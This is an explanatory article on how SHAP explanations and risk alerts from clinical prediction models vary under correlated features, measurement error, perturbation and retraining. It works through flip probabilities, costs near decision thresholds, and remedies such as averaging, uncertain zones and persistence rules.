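Hospital records contain many pairs of measurements that, like perimeter and area, tend to rise and fall together. Mean arterial pressure is roughly a third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic, so systolic and mean pressure usually fall together. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 90/60, with a mean of 70, and the reference is 120/75, with a mean of 90. Three hypothetical versions of a model could then predict the same risk for this patient but produce different explanations.

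| Contribution of blood pressure to the log-odds | Systolic attribution | Mean attribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 × (120 − systolic) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.03 × (90 − mean) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| half of each | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A patient with a blood pressure of 120/45 also has a mean pressure of 70, but the systolic pressure is normal. The total is 0 for the first version, 0.60 for the second and 0.30 for the third, so the predictions differ too. The three versions give the same prediction only for patients whose systolic and mean pressures fall together.

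Retraining also determines which measurement errors affect later predictions. If the recorded systolic pressure is 5 mmHg too low and the mean pressure is correct, the log-odds rise by 0.10 in the systolic version and don't change in the mean version. A hospital should therefore repeat its perturbation tests after each retraining, even if the new model is just as accurate.

Creatinine and urea can cause the same problem because both rise when the kidneys fail. But they are less interchangeable than the two blood pressures, because urea also rises with dehydration or bleeding in the upper gut, when creatinine may hardly change.

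Features built from one vital sign over time may be the most common case. Caraker and colleagues simulated time series and gave their models the latest values and moving averages. For 8 of 30 pairs of features from the same series, the features' order in the explanation flipped in more than 10 percent of comparisons. One value and its five-point average had a correlation of 0.996 and swapped places about half the time. If an alert combines these features under one name, such as "SpO2", the swaps don't matter to the nurse.

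### What happened when researchers changed patients' data

The retraining experiments do not show how explanations respond to changes in a patient's data. In August 2026, researchers reported a test of SHAP on 1,100 patients from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They added Gaussian noise to the data and left out some features, then compared the explanations with the originals. Across noise levels, the rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.858. The lists of selected features had a Jaccard index of 0.778, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists were the same length, about seven of every eight features stayed on the list.

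The researchers concluded that SHAP is resilient to noise in genomic data, and their averages support a moderate version of that claim. One gene, *SPRR1B*, appeared repeatedly in the explanations, which shows that the model relies on it consistently. The researchers took this as confirmation that the model had found a robust biological signal, but the gene would appear just as consistently if the model were relying on a laboratory artefact.

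Karikari studied deliberate attacks on a random forest for diabetes and logistic models for heart disease and stroke, keeping the altered values clinically plausible. The successful attacks used features that could change easily, which were not necessarily the most important ones overall. In the diabetes model, the attack also changed the leading SHAP feature. But the attacks were designed to change the prediction, and a faithful explanation should change with it. The result shows that an attack can mislead a clinician about both the risk and the reasons for it, but not that SHAP is unstable when the prediction stays the same.

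Karikari also tried two defences. Training the models on attacked records stopped every attack tested. Capping extreme values worked only for the linear models, and only against attacks that pushed a reading to its limit. It failed against the many small changes used to attack the random forest, which are more like ordinary measurement error.

A hospital could copy these studies' methods, but the stability figures don't apply to bedside vital signs. Gene measurements have different errors from finger-probe readings, and a ward model rescores the same patient every hour using values that may be old. The figures are also uncertain because the samples are small. The 11.4 percent for the diabetes data in the SHAP study represents 9 of 79 people, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 20 percent.

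Explanations could well be less stable for hospital data than for these datasets, because hospital data often have missing values and rare outcomes. In Caraker's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, removing 10 percent of values at random increased the number of unstable pairs from 12 of 20 to all 20. In another set, with a correlation of 0.8, 7 of 20 pairs were unstable when the two outcomes were equally common, but all 20 were unstable when one outcome was five times as common as the other. Both sets of simulations retrained the models, so they show how much a ranking may change after a model is updated, not after a patient has a new reading.

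### Which remedies make explanations more faithful?

Averaging repeated SHAP runs on the same model reduces sampling error without changing what the explanation describes. When KernelSHAP tests every combination of features, averaging five runs, each with 100 different background records, gives the same result as one run with all 500. The average is therefore closer to the explanation that the full training data would give. Hwang and colleagues recommend also reporting how much the runs differ. For the loan applicant, this would mean listing the range of ranks for each feature and showing that none was reliably in the top three.

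Averaging over retrained models is riskier. Caraker and colleagues propose training at least 25 models and averaging their SHAP importances while the hospital keeps using its original model. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. Perimeter and area needed more models: the flip rate was 29.8 percent for averages of 25 and zero for averages of 50. The zero may be an artefact, because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same. By the paper's formula, averages of 50 new models would still flip about 14 percent of the time, and getting below 5 percent would require about 120 models.

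Even a perfectly stable average of SHAP values across models can misdescribe the model in use. If the hospital's model uses only systolic pressure but the average splits the attribution equally between systolic pressure and another feature, the explanation gives systolic pressure 0.30 when its contribution is 0.60. A nurse who suspects a wrong systolic reading would then underestimate its effect on the score. The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, which is useful to a researcher asking which features predict the outcome. It also explains the prediction accurately if the hospital uses the average of the models' log-odds as its score, because SHAP values for an average of models are the average of their SHAP values. This requires signed attributions for each patient and the same background data for every model.

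Grouping correlated features avoids this problem. In the blood pressure table, the total is 0.60 in all three versions, so an alert that names "blood pressure" is faithful to each of them and doesn't change with retraining. But grouping loses detail. A group named "kidney function" could hide that only urea has risen, which might point to bleeding. Opposite contributions can also cancel, so +0.50 for systolic and −0.40 for mean pressure would appear as a minor +0.10. The alert should therefore show the group's total and let staff open it to see the individual values and attributions.

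Using a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations helps only modestly. In the diabetes data, Hwang and colleagues found that the leading feature differed among five runs of a retrained FT-Transformer for 10.1 percent of people with such a method, compared with 13.9 percent with the usual one. The leading feature can still change after retraining because the method has no basis for ranking one of two features with equal effects above the other.

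Developers can also train models to agree on their reasons. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, train several neural networks together, each with a different random seed or order of training data. A separate small network, the discriminator, looks at each explanation and tries to identify which model it came from. The models learn to predict the outcome while making their explanations hard to tell apart:

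loss = sum of the models' prediction errors − β × sum of the discriminator's errors

A larger β puts more weight on agreement. The final prediction is the average of the models' outputs. On MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records that the team used as time series, the method raised the consistency score about fourfold, from 0.024 to 0.101. This is still below the starting score of the team's breast cancer models, which was 0.123.

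Because this method changes the models themselves, their explanations can become more consistent and still be faithful. But consistency doesn't prove faithfulness. Watson and colleagues point out that the models could fool the discriminator by giving every feature the same importance, and they use separate measures to check that the explanations describe the models accurately. The models could also all rely on systolic pressure when mean pressure would have worked equally well. Their explanations would then agree, but an error in the systolic reading would affect all the models.

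## What does instability near the decision threshold mean?

Any rule that divides a continuous score into two classes will treat some nearly identical patients differently, so an alert that appears or disappears when one reading changes slightly does not by itself show that the model is faulty.

Even if a model gave every patient's exact risk, an alert threshold would still separate patients with nearly identical risks. At a threshold of 0.25, a patient with a risk of 0.251 would trigger an alert and a patient with a risk of 0.249 would not. In the invented model, a heart rate difference of less than half a beat per minute separates those two scores.

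A score can avoid such flips only if no patient is near the threshold. A model that predicted every outcome with certainty would meet this condition, because it would give only scores of 0 and 1. Real risks vary gradually from patient to patient, so some patients will usually be near the threshold.

### How likely is a flip?

For a linear model, a short calculation gives the chance of a flip. An error in one reading changes the log-odds by the error times that reading's coefficient. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, their combined effect also follows a bell curve, centred on zero. Its variance is the sum of the separate variances:

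σ² = sum of (coefficient² × standard deviation of the error²)

The class flips if the combined effect points towards the threshold and is larger than the margin. The share of the bell curve beyond that distance is

chance of a flip = Φ(−margin / σ)

where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 2 points for SpO2 and 3 beats per minute for heart rate, and the lactate is exact. For the invented model,

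σ = √((0.20 × 2)² + (0.03 × 3)²) = √(0.160 + 0.008) = 0.41

The invented patient has a margin of 0.08, and their classification flips about 42 percent of the time. A patient with a risk of 0.10 has a margin of 1.10, and their classification flips about 0.4 percent of the time. SpO2 accounts for 95 percent of the variance, so measuring it more accurately would prevent far more flips than measuring heart rate more accurately.

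This calculation assumes that the errors are centred on the recorded values. If the first and second readings both scatter around an unknown true value, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single reading. This raises σ to 0.58 and the chances to about 45 percent and 3 percent. For a neural network, the slope at the patient's record can replace the coefficient as long as the errors are small. A tree model's prediction changes in steps, so simulation is safer.

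The formula also gives an estimate of the flip rate for a whole hospital. Adding up the chance of a flip over all margins on both sides of the threshold gives

flip rate ≈ 0.80 × σ × (share of patients per unit of log-odds near the threshold)

If each interval of 0.1 in log-odds near the threshold contains 1 percent of patients, the share per unit of log-odds is 10 percent and the flip rate is about 3.3 percent. Doubling either the errors or the number of patients near the threshold doubles the flip rate.

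### Which kind of instability is it?

A flip rate counts every flip equally, although flips can have different causes. Retraining the model can also change a patient's class even when the record stays the same. The table separates four findings and gives an example of each at a threshold of 0.25.

| Finding | Example | Check | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change across the threshold | SpO2 falls by one point and the score rises from 0.235 to 0.273 | compare the change in log-odds with the effect expected from measurement error | the patient is a close call, and the model may be working well |
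| Large jump | SpO2 falls by one point and the score rises from 0.235 to 0.60 | vary the reading in the smallest steps the record allows | the model has a step that the patient's condition probably doesn't justify |
| Move in the wrong direction | SpO2 falls by one point and the score drops from 0.273 to 0.235 | run the direction tests described earlier | sparse data, wrong labels or the effects of past treatment may have misled the model |
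| Disagreement between refitted models | three versions of the model score the same record 0.15, 0.235 and 0.40 | retrain the model repeatedly and score the unchanged record | the training process doesn't determine this patient's risk precisely |

The size of the change in log-odds distinguishes a close call from a jump. The rise from 0.235 to 0.273 is a change of 0.20 in log-odds, about half of σ. The rise from 0.235 to 0.60, caused by an error of only one point, is a change of 1.59 in log-odds, almost four times σ.

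A test report should therefore list the size and direction of each score change as well as the number of flips. It should also include jumps that don't cross the threshold. A model whose score jumps from 0.30 to 0.70 when SpO2 falls by one point has the same defect, but the flip rate doesn't include it because the patient has an alert either way.

### What does a flip cost?

Let B be the benefit of responding to a patient who would otherwise have the outcome, and C the cost of responding to one who would not. The expected gain from acting on an alert is

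risk × B − (1 − risk) × C = (B + C) × (risk − C / (B + C))

The gain is zero when the risk equals C / (B + C), so that is the threshold at which a hospital should start to act. The equation then becomes

expected gain from acting = (B + C) × (risk − threshold)

Near the threshold, the expected gain or loss from responding is close to zero. A threshold of 0.25 means that B is three times C. If C is 1 unit, responding to the invented patient at a risk of 0.235 has an expected gain of 4 × (0.235 − 0.25), or −0.06. An error that triggers this alert therefore does, on average, 6 percent as much harm as one unnecessary response.

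A missed case of sepsis is still serious. Among 1,000 patients with a risk of 0.235, 235 would have the outcome, and responding to them would gain 705 units. Responding to the other 765 would lose 765 units. The gains and losses are both large, but they nearly cancel, and nobody knows in advance which patients will have the outcome.

The next table combines the loss with the chance of a flip, using a σ of 0.41. It treats the original score as the correct risk and measures losses in units of one unnecessary response.

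| Risk | Chance of a flip | Loss if the class flips | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.235 | 42% | 0.06 | 0.025 |
| 0.20 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| 0.15 | 6% | 0.40 | 0.024 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.60 | 0.002 |

The patients whose decisions flip most often do not have the highest expected loss, because their two options were almost equally good. The expected loss is higher for the patient at 0.20, but still only about 5 percent of the loss from one unnecessary response.

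### When flips cost more

The derivation assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about a quarter of patients with a score of 0.25 have the outcome. If half of them do, losing an alert at that score means an expected loss of 4 × (0.50 − 0.25), or one full unit. The second Epic model's score is not an absolute probability, so a hospital would have to convert it to one before using this formula.

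The assumption fails for individual patients when the score jumps by a large amount. If a one-point change in SpO2 moves the score from 0.235 to 0.60, the two scores can't both be close to the patient's risk. If the correct risk is 0.60, missing the alert results in a loss of 1.4 units, more than 20 times the loss in the close call.

The threshold must also reflect the real values of B and C. Suppose the right threshold is 0.10, meaning B is nine times C, but the hospital uses 0.25 because that gave a convenient number of alerts. A patient at 0.235 who loses an alert because of a small error loses 10 × (0.235 − 0.10), or 1.35 units. The problem is mostly the threshold, since every patient between 0.10 and 0.25 misses a worthwhile response even when the readings are exact. Developers can cause the same problem by choosing a threshold to reach a fixed sensitivity.

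The formula covers a single decision, but many models rescore patients every hour. If the invented patient stays stable and the errors are independent from hour to hour, the alert status will differ from the previous hour's 49 percent of the time, which means about 11 changes a day. Each change may interrupt a nurse, and repeated changes may lead staff to ignore the alert. B and C don't include either effect.

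A bias against one group, such as the oximeter error linked to skin tone, also does more harm than the formula suggests. With a bias of 1.5 points, the invented model alerts for patients with dark skin only when their correct risk reaches 0.31, compared with 0.25 for other patients. The loss is at most 0.24 units per patient, but the same patients bear it every time.

### How many patients are near the threshold?

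The RISED framework has two measures that change no inputs at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues define the boundary width as the share of patients whose score is within a chosen distance δ of the threshold:

boundary width = share of patients with |score − threshold| ≤ δ

The threshold flip rate is the share of patients whose class changes when the threshold moves but their scores stay the same, which equals the share with scores between the old and new thresholds. In the synthetic cohort, moving the threshold from 0.50 by 0.05 in one direction reclassified 2.0 percent of patients, and moving it by the same amount in the other direction reclassified 1.6 percent. The boundary width for δ = 0.05 was the sum of the two, 3.6 percent.

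RISED accepts a boundary width of up to 15 percent. It also moves the threshold through 17 values from 0.10 to 0.90 and requires the largest threshold flip rate to be no more than 10 percent. With a starting threshold of 0.50, the largest flip rate is the share of patients with scores between 0.10 and 0.50 or the share between 0.50 and 0.90, whichever is higher. The sweep therefore mostly measures how the scores are spread, and the largest flip rate can be high even when few scores are near the starting threshold.

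All six real cohorts passed the boundary width test, but five failed the sweep and the sixth was inconclusive. On Diabetes 130, almost no predictions flipped when the inputs changed, but the largest threshold flip rate was 49.1 percent. Almost half of the hospital stays probably had scores between 0.10 and 0.50, most of them well below 0.50.

The highest rate, 64.2 percent, came from the BRFSS heart disease survey. Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute it to scores compressed near the decision boundary, but the cohort's boundary width was at most 15 percent. When 21 percent of a population has the disease, a model with limited information should give many people a score between 0.10 and 0.50, and those scores may be accurate.

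Comparing models on the synthetic cohort leads to the same conclusion. The random forest's predictions flipped least often when the inputs changed, but it had the highest rate in the sweep, 30.6 percent, compared with 19.9 percent for XGBoost. A hospital that chose a model by its sweep rate would reject the one whose predictions were most stable under measurement error.

A narrower sweep can still help a hospital that hasn't settled on a threshold. If clinicians are considering values between 0.20 and 0.30, the threshold flip rate shows how many patients that choice affects. Log-odds are again a better scale than probability for the boundary width. A distance of 0.05 around a threshold of 0.25 covers scores from 0.20 to 0.30, but around a threshold of 0.07 it covers 0.02 to 0.12, a sixfold difference in risk. Setting the distance to σ would count the patients whom measurement error could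 plausibly move across the threshold.

### What happens when developers train the model again?

Tests of input sensitivity change the patient's record while keeping the model fixed, whereas tests of refit instability refit the model and score the same record again. If a hospital uses one frozen model, refit instability will never make an alert switch on and off, because the same record always gets the same score. But that score may depend heavily on which patients happened to be in the training data, and updating the model could change it.

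*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2022) proposes a test that developers can run on their own data. They draw a new sample of the same size from the training patients, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and repeat every step of model building. They then score the original patients with the new model. Doing this at least 200 times gives each patient a set of alternative scores. A patient's classification instability index is the share of the new models that put the patient in a different class from the original model.

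They tried this on GUSTO-I, a trial dataset of 40,830 heart attack patients, 2,851 of whom died within 30 days. The table shows the average difference between a patient's risk score from the original model and from the refitted ones. All the models use the same seven predictors. The lasso is a penalty that shrinks coefficients to limit overfitting.

| Patients in the training data | Method | Average difference in risk score |
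|---|---|---|
| 40,830 | logistic regression | 0.0027 |
| 752 | logistic regression with the lasso | 0.019 |
| 752 | random forest | 0.044 |
| 300 | logistic regression | 0.032 |

An average difference of 0.032 is almost half the average risk of 0.07. With 300 training patients, a refitted model could give someone with an original score of 0.5 anything from 0.1 to 0.8. Setting aside some of the 752 patients to recalibrate the random forest increased its average difference to 0.067, partly because fewer patients remained to train it.

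*Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* (Riley, Pate and colleagues, 2023) used the same trial data to show how this instability affects classifications. With 500 training patients, a person with a predicted risk of 0.2 could get a prediction anywhere from about 0 to 0.8 after refitting, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 when the full dataset was used. At a threshold of 0.1, some people with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15 to 20 percent chance of falling below the threshold in another version of the model. The AUROC did not reflect these differences, since it was between 0.77 and 0.82 for 95 percent of the refitted models.

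The flip formula gives a rough estimate of this variation. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 are 0.81 apart in log-odds. If the refitted log-odds follow a bell curve around the original, a 15 to 20 percent chance of crossing that distance implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.0. That is about twice the 0.41 from measurement error in the invented model. The models differ, so the comparison is only an illustration, but training on a few hundred patients can add more uncertainty than an imperfect oximeter.

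Retraining a neural network on the same data can change its predictions, because training starts from random values and processes the data in random order. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained each model ten times on identical data from Stanford's hospital records. The models predicted the 30-day risk of an emergency admission or of an admission for one of three chronic diseases. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the patient rankings from different runs.

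| Predicted admission | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Any emergency | 0.965 | 0.931 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.927 | 0.954 |
| Diabetes | 0.906 | 0.588 |
| Heart failure | 0.987 | 0.885 |

A correlation of 0.588 means that two runs rank about one in five pairs of patients in opposite orders. The diabetes models had only 701 positive examples among about five million predictions, which may explain why the network's rankings varied so much. The rankings agreed better near the top, where a weighted version of the correlation was 0.83. For lung disease, the neural network was more stable than the logistic regression, so the simpler model isn't always more stable.

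Miller and Blume separated the effect of the training sample from that of the random seed in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (March 2026). They trained each model 100 times and calculated two measures for every test patient. The empirical prediction interval width is the width of the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the patient's scores. The empirical decision flip rate is the share of pairs of models that put the patient in different classes. It peaks at about 0.5, when the models split evenly.

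The next table gives the results for simulated patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, just below the threshold of about 0.53. Each cell shows the interval width followed by the decision flip rate.

| What changed between runs | Training patients | Logistic regression | Two-layer neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 500 | 0.260, 0.304 | 0.491, 0.398 |
| Training sample | 5,000 | 0.081, 0.104 | 0.154, 0.155 |
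| Random seed only | 500 | 0, 0 | 0.137, 0.062 |
| Random seed only | 5,000 | 0, 0 | 0.093, 0.069 |

With 500 training patients, the neural network's scores for the same patient spanned 49 percentage points, although its average accuracy was within one point of the logistic regression's. Ten times as much data reduced the spread by about two thirds for both models.

For these patients, the random seed alone produced 28 percent of the interval width with 500 training patients and 60 percent with 5,000. These figures only partly support Miller and Blume's description of the variation from the seed as comparable to that from resampling the data. The zeros for logistic regression also depend on the fitting method. When Miller and Blume used stochastic gradient descent, the kind of random training that neural networks use, its scores varied with the seed as well.

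A patient's predicted risk can vary widely without crossing the decision threshold. In the GUSTO-I data, Miller and Blume found that predictions varied most for high-risk patients, but these patients were so far above the threshold of 0.07 that their classification rarely changed. Riley and colleagues give the example of an interval from 0.3 to 1, which may not matter if clinicians act at a risk of 0.05 or 0.1. They add that a model can improve outcomes for a whole population even if some individuals' scores are unstable. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the model is used to set policy or to discuss risk with an individual patient.

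Net benefit, a standard measure of a model's usefulness, can test this claim. It is the expected gain from the cost derivation, averaged over all patients and divided by B. For the model trained on 300 patients, Riley and Collins found that every refitted version had a positive net benefit at thresholds up to 0.2. Between 0.3 and 0.5, net benefit was positive for some versions and negative for others. The same unstable model might therefore be useful at a low threshold but of doubtful value at a high one.

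### What can a hospital do about flips?

#### Repeat the measurement

Averaging three sets of readings with independent errors divides σ by √3, from 0.41 to 0.24. For the invented patient, this lowers the chance of a flip only from 42 to 37 percent, because the margin is small. Averaging helps more at a risk of 0.20, where the chance falls from 24 to 11 percent, and at 0.15, where it falls from 6 to 0.4 percent. A flip is also more harmful at these risks.

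The benefit of repeating a measurement depends on the errors being independent, so staff should move the probe to another finger or use a different device. They should also average the readings instead of keeping only the last one. They should repeat readings when the score is just below the threshold as well as just above it. If they recheck only patients with alerts and cancel an alert whenever the second score is below the threshold, they will remove true alerts without recovering any missed ones.

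Repeating an SpO2 reading takes about a minute, but a second lactate may take an hour or more. That is a long time to withhold treatment from a patient with possible sepsis, so it makes more sense to respond to the first result while waiting for the second.

#### Show a range

A display could show a range of risk alongside the score. With a σ of 0.41, the 95 percent range for the invented patient is 0.12 to 0.41, which shows that the patient could be on either side of 0.25. This range covers only measurement error. A range from refitted models shows how much the prediction varies between those models. Riley and Collins advise against calling that range a confidence interval, because the term would imply that it probably contains a true risk for the individual.

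There is some indirect evidence that doctors can use information about a model's uncertainty. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tested an interface for a heartbeat classifier that showed 14 physicians the most similar cases from the training data and let them alter the input to see how the output changed. The physicians related the model's uncertainty to clinical features more readily with this interface than with a list of important features, which often led them to rationalise wrong predictions. The study didn't test numerical ranges or risk alerts, but a similar editor would let a nurse enter an SpO2 of 91 instead of 92 and see that the alert depends on that one-point difference.

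Staff who misread a range may also delay treatment. If they wait until the whole range is above 0.25, they will not act until the score reaches 0.43. Under the cost derivation, they should act when the risk itself exceeds 0.25, however wide the range is.

#### Use an uncertain zone

A hospital could replace the two classes with three: routine care, an early recheck and a full response. If the early recheck class extends one σ on either side of the threshold, it covers scores from 0.18 to 0.33. Measurement error then moves a patient directly from routine care to a full response at most 2 percent of the time.

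Patients near the zone's two boundaries will flip too. A patient with a score of 0.18 will move between routine care and a recheck about half the time. These flips matter less because a recheck is a small step up from routine care. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label instead marks unusual inputs, which can have scores far from the threshold.

The drawback is that patients with scores between 0.25 and 0.33, who used to get an immediate response, now wait for a recheck. If a patient at 0.33 never gets the response, the expected loss is about a third of a unit. The hospital should therefore set a time limit for the recheck and, before introducing the zone, count how many patients would fall in it.

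#### Require persistence

Some systems could wait for two consecutive scores above the threshold before raising an alert. If the errors are independent, the invented patient has a 42 percent chance of crossing the threshold at each score but only an 18 percent chance of doing so twice in a row. Waiting helps less when errors persist, because a wrong lactate value that the pipeline carries forward for six hours can keep the score above the threshold throughout a two-hour wait.

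For a patient whose risk is clearly high, the rule delays the alert by one scoring interval, which is 15 minutes for the second Epic model and an hour for COMPOSER. The delay is longer for patients just above the threshold, because one low score restarts the count. If a patient's risk stays at 0.30, each score has a 73 percent chance of being above 0.25. The rule then raises the average wait for an alert from 1.4 hourly scores to 3.2, a delay of almost two hours. A patient who leaves the ward or deteriorates in that time may not get an alert in time.

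Applying persistence when the alert switches off is safer. If the alert starts at 0.25 but ends only when the score falls below 0.18, the first alert comes as early as before. For the invented patient, the number of changes falls from about 11 to 6 a day. However, some alerts will stay on after the patient has recovered. The system with alert episodes described at the start follows a similar principle.

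#### Average several models

Averaging the outputs of several trained models can reduce refit instability. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues built ten averages, each combining ten neural networks that predicted emergency admissions. Averaging raised the rank correlation between runs from 0.931 to 0.980, higher than for the logistic regression, while the AUROC stayed at 0.911. Among the 30 patients with the highest predicted risk, the shares of women and men varied by 10 percentage points between single networks but only 5 between averages.

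The hospital has to train, store and run ten networks instead of one, though this need not noticeably delay alerts. Averaging can also cause missed cases. If only a few of the networks give a high score to a patient with an unusual illness, the others will pull the average down, possibly below the threshold. Because averages tend to be less extreme than individual scores, the hospital should recheck the calibration and threshold.

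These ten networks all learned from the same patients, so averaging them mainly removes the variation due to the random seed. In Miller and Blume's simulation with 500 training patients, that variation was the smaller part of the instability, and a larger training set would have helped more. Averaging also does little about a wrong reading, because if the probe shows 92 when the correct value is 90, all ten networks receive 92.
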